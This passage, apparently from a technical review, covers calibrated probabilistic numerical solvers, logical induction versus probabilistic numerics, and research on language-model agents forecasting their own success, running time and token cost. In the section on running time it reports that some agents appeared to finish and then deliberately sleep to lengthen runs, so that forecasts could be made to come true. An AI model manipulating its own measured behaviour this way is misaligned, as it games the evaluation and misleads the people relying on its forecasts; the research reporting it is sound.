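If x* comes from a normal prior with mean x₀ and covariance Σ₀, the error has mean zero and covariance GΣ₀Gᵀ. The probabilistic version of the solver reports exactly this covariance, so it is strongly calibrated. Hegde, Pförtner and Cockayne (2026), in *Affine Tracing*, prove this for essentially all solvers of this form, including Bayesian solvers with search directions fixed in advance. CG is not among them, because its G changes with the solution.

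The Gauss–Seidel method solves the first equation for the first unknown, the second for the second, and so on, always using the latest values. For the equations 2x₁ + x₂ = 3 and x₁ + 3x₂ = 4, one pass starting from zero gives x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 0.83. If each unknown has a prior variance of 1, the stated standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.17. Both true values are 1, so the errors are also 0.5 and 0.17. After one step of BayesCG on the same equations, the stated standard deviations were 3.6 times the errors.

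In their 2025 paper, Hegde and colleagues used Gauss–Seidel in computation-aware Gaussian processes, the family of methods to which IterGP belongs. The researchers prove that a calibrated solver makes the whole method calibrated, provided that its covariance does not depend on the measurements and its estimate is a linear function of them, plus a constant. They then ran 1,000 simulations with five solver iterations each:

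| Solver | p-value of the test for uniform percentiles |
|---|---|
| Gauss–Seidel | 0.6689 |
| Bayesian solver with random directions | 0.6802 |
| BayesCG | 0.0084 |

The histogram of percentiles for BayesCG had a hump in the middle, so its error bars were too wide. A calibrated method would produce percentiles this uneven in fewer than 1% of such experiments. The solver with random directions is calibrated but converges slowly. Gauss–Seidel gave more accurate predictions than BayesCG in the early iterations, but BayesCG was more accurate later. Gauss–Seidel also has to run again for each new set of prediction points, so it is practical mainly when there are few points.

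Hegde and colleagues also ran the test on real data, global air temperatures at one moment in January 2024, with 64,700 training points and 100 held-out points. The p-value for Gauss–Seidel was 0.4707, so the test found no sign of miscalibration. The theorem gives no guarantee here, and passing on 100 points from one map is weak evidence of calibration, especially since errors at different places may be related.

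Calibrated solvers have tended to be slower than miscalibrated ones. Multigrid methods, which correct large-scale errors on a coarse grid and small-scale errors on a fine one, could be both fast and calibrated, but working out their covariances by hand is laborious. The software in *Affine Tracing* follows the operations in an ordinary solver's code and builds the probabilistic version automatically. On a simulated problem with 10,000 training points, its multigrid solvers reduced prediction error more than BayesCG or Gauss–Seidel did in the same running time. On 36,450 temperature readings, their error again fell quickly but then levelled off, and BayesCG reached similar accuracy by the end of its run. These comparisons measured predictive performance, so the evidence for calibration is still the theorem.

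### Uncertainty about a matrix inverse

*Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* (Fifen, Karambal and Hennig, 2026) extends the approach from solving equations to approximating the inverse A⁻¹. The Lanczos algorithm, a close relative of CG, approximates the inverse within the directions it has explored and assigns zero to all others. This can leave out most of the inverse. If A multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 0.1, A⁻¹ multiplies them by 0.01 and 10, so a run that has explored only the first direction misses the larger part. The new method keeps the exact link between the explored and unexplored directions and gives most of the unexplored ones a single average variance, which it estimates with random probes.

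The Laplace approximation represents uncertainty about a neural network's weights by a normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse of a matrix. One test of the numerical method used a network with 11,878 weights that classifies images of clothing, which is small enough to compute this inverse exactly for comparison. The negative log-likelihood is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, so lower is better.

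| Covariance of the weights | Negative log-likelihood | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None (weights fixed at their trained values) | 0.2613 | 0.0275 |
| 1,000 directions, with the prior variance in all others | 0.3509 | 0.1142 |
| New method, 1,000 directions | 0.2499 | 0.0168 |
| Exact inverse | 0.2498 | 0.0154 |

The difference between the new method and the exact inverse was within the variation between runs. Using the prior variance for the unexplored directions was worse than ignoring uncertainty about the weights, so the amount of variance matters a lot. The ECE here measures how well calibrated the network's predictions about clothing are, not whether the stated uncertainty about A⁻¹ matches the actual error over many problems.

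### Problems from outside the prior

A failed calibration test reveals an unsuitable prior, a faulty update or a programming error. A pass shows that the method is calibrated on average over the prior, but this average can hide large differences between problems. In the measurement example, the correct Bayesian method's 95% intervals contain the truth 95% of the time on average, but 99.4% of the time when θ is 0 and only 41% when θ is 3. Values near 3 are rare under the prior, so they hardly affect the average. If the method is used on problems where θ has a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, its coverage falls to 62%, the same as mirror Bayes's.

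Cockayne and colleagues tested a related mismatch, in which a fraction of the measurements came from an unrelated source. The test rejected strong calibration for both the ordinary Bayesian method and variants designed to be robust to such errors. They also suggest testing with true answers from a different distribution, but leave this for later work.

Linear solvers can have the same problem because their stated covariance often does not depend on the right-hand side, b. If the right-hand sides in the Gauss–Seidel example were 30 and 40, the errors after one sweep would be ten times as large, but the error bars would be the same. The randomised version of BayesCG is an exception. Its calibration comes from the noise it adds, so the method is calibrated for every solution, whatever the prior, as long as the later steps capture nearly all of the error.

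One could instead fit the prior to the computed values, but the covariance would then depend on the data, and the theorem on computation-aware Gaussian processes would no longer apply. Hennig and colleagues point out that a computer evaluating a function also has the function's source code, and can in principle use it to check how many times the function is differentiable before choosing a prior.

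## Are the two theories about the same kind of uncertainty?

Logical induction and probabilistic numerics both assign probabilities to answers that are already fixed, but people who work on one rarely discuss the other. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant et al.) cites the call for work on probabilistic numerics as one sign of interest in computations that require too many resources to run. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al.) calls the two approaches similar in spirit and names one difference, the range of questions each covers. Nobody seems to have published a more detailed comparison, so the one below is original and is based on each theory's definitions and theorems.

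Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, distinguish three replies to Savage's complaint about betting on a remote digit of π. One can replace the digit with a quantity that the theory allows people to be unsure about, weaken the rules of coherent belief, or accept that bettors are incoherent and measure how incoherent they are.

They use a betting game that Bruno de Finetti devised. A bookie names a price p for a quantity X, a gambler picks a stake α, which may be negative, and the bookie receives α(X − p). The prices are incoherent if the gambler can choose stakes that guarantee a profit. Let X be the sixth decimal digit of π, which is 2. The only coherent price is then 2. A bookie who doesn't know the digit might name 4.5, the average of the digits 0 to 9, and would be certain to lose 2.5 on a stake of 1.

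### Replacing the digit

The statistician I. J. Good imagined an assistant, the Statistician's Stooge, who sees all the data but passes on only what the statistician asks for. Seidenfeld and colleagues use this assistant to produce a coherent belief about the sixth decimal of π.

Suppose a point lands at random in a circle of radius √2 centred on the origin. The square with corners at (±1, ±1) just fits inside. The square has area 4 and the circle has area 2π, so the point lands in the square with probability 2/π. A statistician who knows only that π begins 3.14159 can calculate her probability to four decimals, 0.6366, but she doesn't know it exactly, so she cannot tell whether a bet at 0.63662 is in her favour.

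The assistant therefore tells her only whether each point fell inside some region S, without saying which region it is. S covers an unknown fraction θ of the circle. She can coherently be unsure about θ, so she starts with a uniform prior and updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose that after 10¹⁶ points, the fraction inside is 0.63661977236. She is then more than 99.9% sure that θ lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The assistant knows that θ = 2/π, so he can convert this to a range for π, from 3.14159202 to 3.14159296. Every number in that range has a 2 as its sixth decimal, so he can report that she is at least 99.9% sure of the digit.

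The weakness of this reply is that the substitute leaves out what she knows about the real quantity. The assistant has to hide the fact that S is the inscribed square, although he needs that fact to classify the points. Seidenfeld and colleagues ask how she could state precisely what she knows about π, so that he could find a suitable substitute. Her uniform prior ignores even the five decimals she already has, since it gives a probability of only two in a million to the values of θ that fit 3.14159. A narrower prior would correct this, but she may also know Machin's formula for π, whose first few terms are

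16(1/5 − 1/(3·5³) + 1/(5·5⁵) − 1/(7·5⁷) + 1/(9·5⁹)) − 4/239 ≈ 3.1415926.

These six fractions are enough to determine the digit, which the assistant used 10¹⁶ random points to find. A substitute that reflected everything her knowledge implies would again be the constant 2/π, and she could not coherently be unsure about it.

Probabilistic numerics resembles this reply. The function to be integrated has a formula, but the method models it as a random draw from the prior and uses only a finite list of its values. The method's designer has the same role as the assistant. Cockayne and colleagues quote Michael Osborne, one of the field's founders, as saying that the prior describes a hypothetical agent that "we are allowed to design".

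The fit is loose because the values come from the real function, and the method can choose informative ones instead of waiting for random points. The designer can also build known facts into the prior. Cockayne and colleagues recall an example from Persi Diaconis, the function

f(x) = exp(cosh((x + x² + cos x)/(3 + sin x³))).

The designer can see from the formula that f is smooth, positive and below 20 between 0 and 1, and can build this into the prior. The designer cannot readily see whether f has a single peak. The formula also determines the integral's exact value, but the designer cannot put that value into the prior without finishing the computation. The objection to the assistant therefore still applies, because the distribution leaves out anything the formula implies that the designer has not encoded.

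### Weakening the rules

Several philosophers and statisticians have instead changed what coherence demands. Daniel Garber applied the laws of logic only to "and", "or" and "not", so a claim about a digit counts as a unit with no internal structure. Haim Gaifman restricted the rules of entailment, so two logically equivalent sentences can have different probabilities. De Finetti allowed people to set prices for A and for B separately without having to set one for "A and B". Hacking, as Seidenfeld and colleagues read him, let each person decide which possibilities to consider.

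Logical induction is closest to this group. Garrabrant and colleagues present their criterion as a weaker version of the rule against Dutch books, and say their approach is similar in spirit to Hacking's, though they find his methods unsatisfactory. Their definition of a plausible world also uses a restriction very like Garber's. For example, until the deductive process settles the sixth decimal of π, that digit is still a 7 in some plausible world.

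Seidenfeld and colleagues object that most of these weaker rules are still too strict, because a real person's reasoning need not follow any of them. This objection barely applies to logical induction, which imposes no rule on the prices of any single day. They also ask what difference remains between coherent and incoherent prices under Hacking's proposal. In logical induction, the difference is whether an efficient trader can keep making money. Their remaining objection, that none of the proposals includes a theory of decision, does apply to logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge is not a decision-making algorithm.

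### Measuring incoherence

Seidenfeld and colleagues prefer to concede that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent and ask how incoherent it is. Suppose exactly one of three tickets will pay $1, and a bookie buys them for 60, 70 and 20 cents. The bookie spends $1.50 to receive $1, and so is certain to lose a third of the money at risk. Rounding coherent prices to ten decimal places can also make them incoherent, but the certain loss would be a tiny fraction of the money at risk.

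The result depends on whose money is at risk. If the gambler sells the bookie only the two most expensive tickets, the gambler gains at least 30 cents and risks 70, a rate of 3/7. For a single fixed quantity, Seidenfeld and colleagues divide the certain loss by the size of the stake, so the degree of incoherence is |c − p|, where c is the true value and p is the price. A price of 10 cents for the true claim "the sixth decimal of π is 2" has a degree of incoherence of 0.9.

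An incoherent reasoner can still use Bayes' rule. Suppose a bookie prices three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to 0.9 instead of 1. The bookie must also price a bet on the third outcome, with stakes returned if the second happens. Bayes' rule gives 0.4/(0.2 + 0.4) ≈ 0.67, and Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that prices set this way do not increase the bookie's guaranteed rate of loss.

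The statistician therefore does not need the assistant. She can admit that 2/π is a constant, start with a uniform distribution anyway, and update it on the random points. With probability 1, her distribution concentrates on 2/π and her degree of incoherence falls to zero. The theorem requires independent samples whose probabilities, given each possible value of θ, are coherent. Machin's formula provides no such samples, so the theorem does not cover the most efficient ways of learning about π.

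The measure is also a poor guide to calibration. Suppose a tenth of remote digits are sevens and nobody can tell which. Assigning 10% to every claim "this digit is a 7" gives an average degree of incoherence of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Assigning zero to every claim gives only 0.1, so a reasoner who tried to minimise average incoherence would treat a seven as impossible at every digit. Under the Brier score, the 10% forecaster correctly gets the better (lower) result, 0.09 against 0.10.

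One might also doubt that failing to meet an impossible standard is a fault. Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, argues that a norm does not apply to real agents if no computable agent could satisfy it. This argument does not excuse someone who is unsure about a digit of π, because every digit is computable and the proposed standard ignores limits on time and memory. Lopez-Wild also objects that the ideal theory treats a careful planner and someone who relies on horoscopes as equally irrational, but measuring how incoherent each one is could distinguish them.

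Logical induction also resembles this reply in part, since it allows incoherent prices on any given day, but it provides no measure of how bad they are. A Bayesian numerical method needs such a measure less, because its beliefs are coherent once one accepts the substitute.

### The theories side by side

| | Logical induction | Bayesian probabilistic numerics |
|---|---|---|
| What is unknown | The truth of every sentence in a formal language | One object, such as a function, and a quantity that depends on it |
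| What counts as evidence | Theorems from the deductive process | The values that the information operator returns |
| Where calibration holds | Along an infinite sequence of actual claims | On average over problems drawn from the prior |
| After how much computation | In the limit, with no general bound on the wait | After any number of steps |
| Whether its own beliefs can be the subject | Yes | Not in general, though some methods can calculate their later error bars |
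| Whether the next step may depend on the answer | Yes, because the theorems hold for every deductive process | Only through values that the update has already taken into account |
| Cost | Far too high for practical use | Ranges from slightly to far above that of an ordinary method |

Neither theory guarantees anything about a single pending computation, because their guarantees are averages. The calibration theorems for logical induction cover the claims the reasoner encounters, but they give no bound on how long calibration takes. A Bayesian numerical method is calibrated from the start, but only on average over a population of problems that may not resemble the ones people give it.

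The row on the next step shows why some adaptive methods work and BayesCG fails. Hennig and colleagues point out that an integration method can use surprising values to decide where to evaluate the function next. This does no harm, because the method has already updated on those values. But BayesCG's formulas leave out the information its search directions give about the solution. A logical inductor doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't choose its next step.

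Both theories rule out predictable changes of mind. In a logical inductor, the gap between today's probability and the expected value of tomorrow's shrinks to zero only in the limit. For a Bayesian numerical method the two are exactly equal at every step. Cockayne and colleagues build this into their definition of conditional probability, which requires that

μ(f) = ∫ μᵃ(f) dμ_A(a),

where μ(f) is the present expectation of a quantity f, μᵃ(f) is the expectation after the method computes the values a, and μ_A is the distribution of those values under the prior. The equality holds on average over the prior, so on a badly matched problem the beliefs may still drift in a predictable direction.

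The clearest practical difference between the two theories is how much computation their methods need. Hennig and colleagues tested a probabilistic integration method on an astronomy problem with 19 variables, in which the integral measures how well a two-planet model explains observations of a star. The method chose its own evaluation points, and in the same running time it was much more accurate than two methods based on random sampling. The logical induction algorithm needs too much computation for anyone to run it on a problem of this size.

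### One integral in both theories

The integral of t² from 0 to 1 is ⅓, so every digit after the decimal point is a 3. A reasoner that has not finished the computation can hold beliefs about each digit.

With a Brownian prior and a step of 0.25, probabilistic numerics gives a normal distribution with mean 0.34375 and standard deviation 0.072, which implies a 51% probability that the first decimal is a 3. The distribution is so wide compared with the spacing of later digits that it gives each value of every later decimal a probability of almost exactly 10%. After 1,000 steps, it gives a probability of 87% that the third decimal is a 3, and still gives 10% to each value from the fifth decimal on, although its estimate is by then correct to six decimals.

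Logical induction gives no guarantee about any particular decimal on any particular day. But a program can quickly list the claims "the nth decimal of this integral is a 3", all of which are theorems. The probability that the reasoner assigns to the nth claim on day n therefore converges to 1, even though the reasoner may not have seen a proof of it. If the function is 4/(1 + t²), the integral is π, and this probability approaches 10%, provided that no efficient method can find a pattern in the digits. Under the Brownian prior, the numerical method treats remote digits of both integrals in the same way.

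A better prior would solve this particular problem. Suppose the designer splits the prior probability equally between quadratic functions with random coefficients and Brownian paths. The five computed values lie exactly on a parabola, which has probability zero for a Brownian path, so the method becomes certain that the function is t² and that every digit is a 3. But the designer has to think of quadratics in advance, whereas a logical inductor's market eventually includes every efficient trader that could profit from a pattern.

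Early models of numerical error had a similar weakness. Cockayne and colleagues recount that Hull and Swenson modelled rounding error in 1966 by replacing the last digit of each stored number with a random one. Numerical analysts objected to treating numerical errors as independent random disturbances, because they can be highly structured.

### One kind of uncertainty or two

There is a good case that both theories describe the same kind of uncertainty. A coin that has already landed is as fixed as a digit of π. Hosni and Landes (2023), in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, credit Émile Borel with the point that it still makes sense to be unsure how the coin landed. In both cases, the person lacks a fact. Cockayne and colleagues see no difference between their use of probability and the traditional statistics of a fixed but unknown parameter. Ek (2024), in *Machine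 Learning and the Physical World*, quotes a passage that assigns a probability of 1/10 to the sixth decimal place of a number in a table of logarithms being a 6, although anyone willing to make the effort could work it out. Demski and Garrabrant observe that mathematicians also seem to find uncertainty about mathematics no harder to reason with than uncertainty about the world.

The argument that they are different is that a coin could have landed the other way without contradicting anything its owner knows, whereas a different sixth decimal of π would contradict arithmetic. Probabilistic numerics avoids this contradiction by leaving out the function's formula and using only its computed values. Many functions pass through those values, so each is a real alternative, and ordinary probability can handle the uncertainty. A logical inductor keeps the definition of π among its axioms and has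 to assign probabilities before it has worked out what those axioms imply.

The two theories also treat learning differently. In the standard theory, beliefs change only when new evidence arrives, and old evidence has already had its full effect. Yet astronomers had known about the odd drift in Mercury's orbit for decades when it became evidence for general relativity. They had no new observation, only a new theory and the discovery that it implied the drift. Garrabrant and colleagues call the status of this problem in their theory interesting but unclear. A numerical method cannot represent such a discovery unless the designer adds it as another computed value.

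A numerical method also assumes that its own arithmetic is correct. It has to invert a matrix to find the distribution for an integral, and it treats the inverse as known. IterGP models uncertainty about that inverse, but assumes that the further calculations in its formulas are exact. Cockayne and colleagues chose not to model rounding error because it was insignificant in their examples. That is sensible engineering, but a theory of ordinary uncertainty then covers one chosen part of the computation and assumes logical omniscience about the rest.

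The people in these examples may well have the same kind of uncertainty, but the two theories represent it differently. Probabilistic numerics describes a reasoner who knows only a few facts and has worked out everything that follows from them, while logical induction describes one who knows enough to determine the answer but has not yet worked it out. Someone forecasting their own work can take either position. A system that has solved 60% of similar equations can forecast a 60% chance of solving the next one, and will be calibrated if the new equations resemble the old ones. But the system already has the text of the next equation, which may contain a feature that makes it easy or impossible to solve. A forecast based only on the past success rate leaves that out, just as the assistant's substitute leaves out what the statistician knows about π.

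## What agents say when asked to forecast their own success, time and cost

The simplest way to get a language model's forecast of its own work is to ask for one. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question, which varies between models because they know different things. In one method, they added an extra output to the network, separate from its next-token predictions, and trained it to return the probability. In the other, they trained the model to answer the question "With what confidence could you answer this question?" in text, with a percentage in steps of 10%.

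Both methods need a training target, which the researchers approximated by sampling many answers to each question. If 12 of 30 answers are right, for example, the target is 40%, which is an estimate of p, the chance that a random rollout succeeds. The version in words did not do much better on unfamiliar kinds of question. The researchers had hoped it would, and they still thought it worth returning to.

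Most later studies put the question in words to models not specially trained to answer it. They also ask about longer tasks done by agents, which are language models that use tools such as a command line in a loop until they stop. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, call the new quantity P(IS), the probability that "I succeed". An agent may need dozens of steps to fix a bug, each depending on what the earlier ones turned up, so it has much more to forecast than whether it knows a fact.

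### Before the work starts

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 Python programming tasks. They showed the model a task, told it not to solve the task, and asked how likely it was to succeed in a single attempt. They also warned it that wrongly predicting success could lead to a very costly mistake. The models attempted the tasks in separate sessions.

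Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and tended to be better at telling the two kinds of task apart. The GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues let the models act on their forecasts. Each model received nine contracts in a row, each of which paid $1 for a correct program and charged $1 for an incorrect one. The model gave its probability of success, accepted or declined the contract, and learned the result if it had accepted. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would have earned nothing on average, even if the model's probabilities ranked the tasks well. Accepting only the tasks it would solve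 would have earned an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so the gain came from being more selective with the ability it already had to tell likely successes from likely failures. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and made almost no profit. Every model kept forecasting an average success rate above 50%.

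This experiment also helps answer the objection that a stated probability may be just words. For each level of accumulated profit, the researchers looked for a stated probability above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. Such thresholds accounted for nearly all the decisions. The models chose sensibly given their stated probabilities, but those probabilities were too high.

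Newer models are still overconfident. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, and a much larger one, GLM-5.2, on command-line agent tasks from two benchmarks, TBLite (100 tasks) and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks). The models saw only the task description and gave their chance of success as a single number. The study averaged five replies per task and compared the average with the success rate over up to 32 attempts, which estimates p more reliably than a single run would.

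| | True success rate, TBLite | Overestimate | True success rate, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

All three models lowered their forecasts for the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell. On TBLite, their Brier scores (lower is better) ranged from 0.21 for GLM-5.2 to 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. Although the models had read each task, they did no better than if they had forecast their overall success rate every time, which would have scored 0.20 for GLM-5.2 and 0.24 for Qwen3.5-9B.

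One possible reason is that agents may judge how manageable a task looks without accounting for their own ability. On one Terminal-Bench task, GLM-5.2 and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B both gave themselves an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. The models do sometimes take their own limits into account. On another task, GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and succeeded 29 times, while Qwen3.5-9B forecast 18% and succeeded once.

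### During the work and after it

Kaddour and colleagues tested whether forecasts of an agent's success improve once it has begun a task and knows more about it. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines in four files on average, and three models: GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. For each task, one agent did the work, and separate agents built on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success at different stages. The estimating agents could read files but not run code or tests.

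The table gives the average estimate at each stage, with the AUROC in brackets.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
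| After the work, ordinary review | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

During the run, the average estimates fell towards the true success rate, and for Claude they fell below it. This may not reflect learning, because the estimates fell by similar amounts on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. The averages for the two groups stayed within five points of each other throughout, and Claude's estimates fell further on successes (46 points) than on failures (38). GPT's calibration improved between the first quarter and the third, with its ECE falling from 0.32 to 0.19, but its AUROC stayed at 0.53.

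Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64. But Gemini solved only 22 of the tasks, and with so few successes the 0.64 figure has a margin of error of about 0.14.

The steady fall in estimates is itself a sign of poor forecasting, because a consistent forecaster's estimates should not drift in a predictable direction. Claude's estimates fell over the run on 97% of tasks.

For all three models, forecasts made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished work did. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution raises the reviewer's confidence and draws attention away from what makes the task hard. In one case, the agent that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on knowing an exact setting in the Chromium browser. After seeing tidy code, the reviewer estimated 82%, but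 the solution failed.

The evidence for this advantage is weak, and it is safer to conclude that seeing the finished work did not clearly help. GPT's AUROC was 0.62 before the work (95% interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 afterwards (0.46 to 0.70). Claude's intervals also overlap, and Gemini's two figures differ by only 0.02. If the timing made no difference, three independent comparisons would all differ in the same direction one time in four.

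Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the estimates and improved calibration, with Claude's expected calibration error (ECE) falling from 0.37 to 0.24. In one task, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix that later failed an 85% chance of working. The bug-finding reviewer gave it 25%, having traced the new field further and found that another function would still leave it out of the output. Each bug-finding review cost 52 cents, compared with 23 cents for an ordinary one.

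A reviewer's estimates can fall because it has found real faults or because the instruction lowers all its estimates. To tell these apart, the researchers compared how much the estimates fell on successes and on failures. GPT's fell by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so the instruction mostly lowered its estimates regardless of outcome. Claude's fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. This suggests that these two models found real faults, though the difference between successes and failures was not statistically significant for either.

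Platt scaling can also lower the stated probabilities, by fitting an S-shaped curve that converts them into observed success rates. It cut the ECE of GPT's ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. But rescaling requires a record of past successes and failures, and it does not change the order of the forecasts, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. Because the forecasts barely separate successes from failures, most of the rescaled ones must lie fairly close to 35%, similar to those of the forecaster who said 40% for every problem.

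The Brier scores support the same conclusion as on the command-line tasks. Each model scored best with the bug-finding prompt, at 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude. Forecasting each model's overall success rate for every task would have scored better, at 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

Barkan and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which the working agents forecast their own success. Ten models attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 70 tool calls, and estimated their chance of success after each call. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, the opposite of what happened with Claude Opus 4.5. Their discrimination first improved, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but later fell below its starting level as their confidence gradually rose on the other tasks too.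 Four of the ten models discriminated significantly better after submitting their work than after the first call. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the rest.

Not all agents are overconfident. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports a preliminary study in which agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch and then guessed their own scores, which depended on how many hidden tests the new program passed. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 passed 60–65% of the tests and overestimated their scores by 20 points on average. Claude Opus 5 passed 97% and usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points. On two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%, it guessed 86%. A model whose guesses stay in the eighties will overestimate its score on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones, so the direction of the error depends on the choice of tasks as well as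 on the model.

### How long the work will take

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also tested forecasts of running time on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks. The tasks ranged from answering exam questions to training a small model. They asked Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra how many minutes each task would take. The same agents did the tasks in separate sessions with no time limit.

The researchers measured each miss as a factor, so a forecast of 10 minutes for a 20-minute run and one of 40 minutes both miss by a factor of two. They also fitted the line

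log T̂ = α + β log T,

where T̂ is the forecast and T the actual time. The slope β is 1 if forecasts grow in proportion to the real times and 0 if the agent's forecasts do not vary with them.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical miss | 2.6 times | 2.9 times | 3.8 times |
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 66% | 83% |
| Average forecast ÷ actual time | 1.3 | 1.4 | about 3 |
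| Slope β | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.89 |

The averages are geometric means, which suit ratios. The slopes are close to 1, so the agents could tell long tasks from short ones. Sol's larger misses come mostly from consistent overestimation, which a user could correct by dividing its forecasts by three. If the errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, this would reduce Sol's typical miss to a factor of about 2.5. Correcting for Fable's average error would barely change its typical miss, because its forecasts are already nearly right on average.

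People usually make the opposite mistake and underestimate how long their own work will take, a tendency that psychologists call the planning fallacy.

In a preliminary study, researchers gave Sol and Opus 5 the task description alone, then added documentation, then a sandbox to explore. The extra information did not make either model's forecasts consistently more accurate, and Sol's became longer.

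The researchers had agents forecast and work in separate sessions because a forecast can influence the work that follows. When they asked agents to work for a set time, Astra typically missed the requested duration by a factor of 1.18. Its forecasts of how long it would run without a set time were much further off. An agent with this much control over its running time could make almost any forecast come true by stopping early or stretching the work. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed, the agent appeared to finish and then deliberately slept, which made the run longer.

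For 23 finished runs, the researchers asked each agent how long it had taken. The answers were close when the agents had the ordinary session record. When the researchers removed timestamps and other explicit time cues, Sol's typical error grew from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38, and the errors of Fable and Astra reached a factor of about 2.6. The agents had apparently relied on cues in the record, such as file dates and test reports, and had no other reliable way to tell how long they had worked.

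This condition also removed the models' hidden reasoning, so the lack of time cues may not explain the whole change. The largest errors from Sol and Astra came from short exam questions. On the longer tasks, estimates made without time cues were typically off by a factor of 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. The length of a record also gives a rough indication of running time. In an earlier set of 200 Claude Code runs, the number of visible events correlated with running time at 0.91, compared with 0.86 for the agents' own reports.

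### How many tokens it will take

Providers usually charge for the tokens a model reads and writes. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They then asked the same models to forecast their token use. The forecasting agent could explore the code and run existing tests, but had to return an estimate instead of a solution.

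All eight models underestimated their token use. The correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39 at best, for the tokens that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote. Those forecasts accounted for about 15% of the variation between tasks. Forecasts of the tokens read were usually worse, and stayed low even when the models read millions of tokens.

Forecasting sometimes cost more than doing the task, a practical example of Savage's complaint about the cost of thinking. For Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, the forecast cost more than twice as much as the task, but their correlations were not the best. GPT-5.2's forecast cost less than 6% as much as the task and still had a moderate correlation.

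Some of the error is unavoidable, because repeated runs of the same task differ. Across four runs of a task, the highest token count was about twice the lowest on average, and in extreme cases 30 times the lowest. If the variation is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, a forecaster who knew each task's typical token count would still be off by a factor of about 1.3. If running times vary by similar proportions, chance explains only a small part of errors by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8.

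*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' forecasts with those of a statistical model trained on records of past runs. At the start of a task, the agents' 90% intervals contained the true figure only 52.7% of the time. The statistical model's intervals were about twice as wide and contained it 82.0% of the time, still short of the intended 90%.

For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, the agent's own forecast of its token use at the start was off by 152,000 tokens on average, and TokenCast's was off by 144,000. The gap widened during the run, when both forecast the remaining tokens after each model call. The agent's average error was then 126,000 tokens, and TokenCast's was 80,000. TokenCast makes its forecasts without querying a language model, using simple facts about the run such as the length of the last input, the number of items left in the plan and the number of calls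 without progress. The agent had access to much the same facts but made less use of them.

The researchers also compared both methods with a baseline that always predicts the median of past runs. Averaged over four kinds of forecast, the errors in GPT-5.4's own forecasts were 94% as large as the baseline's, and TokenCast's were 69% as large. As with success, asking the agent was little better than using its past record.

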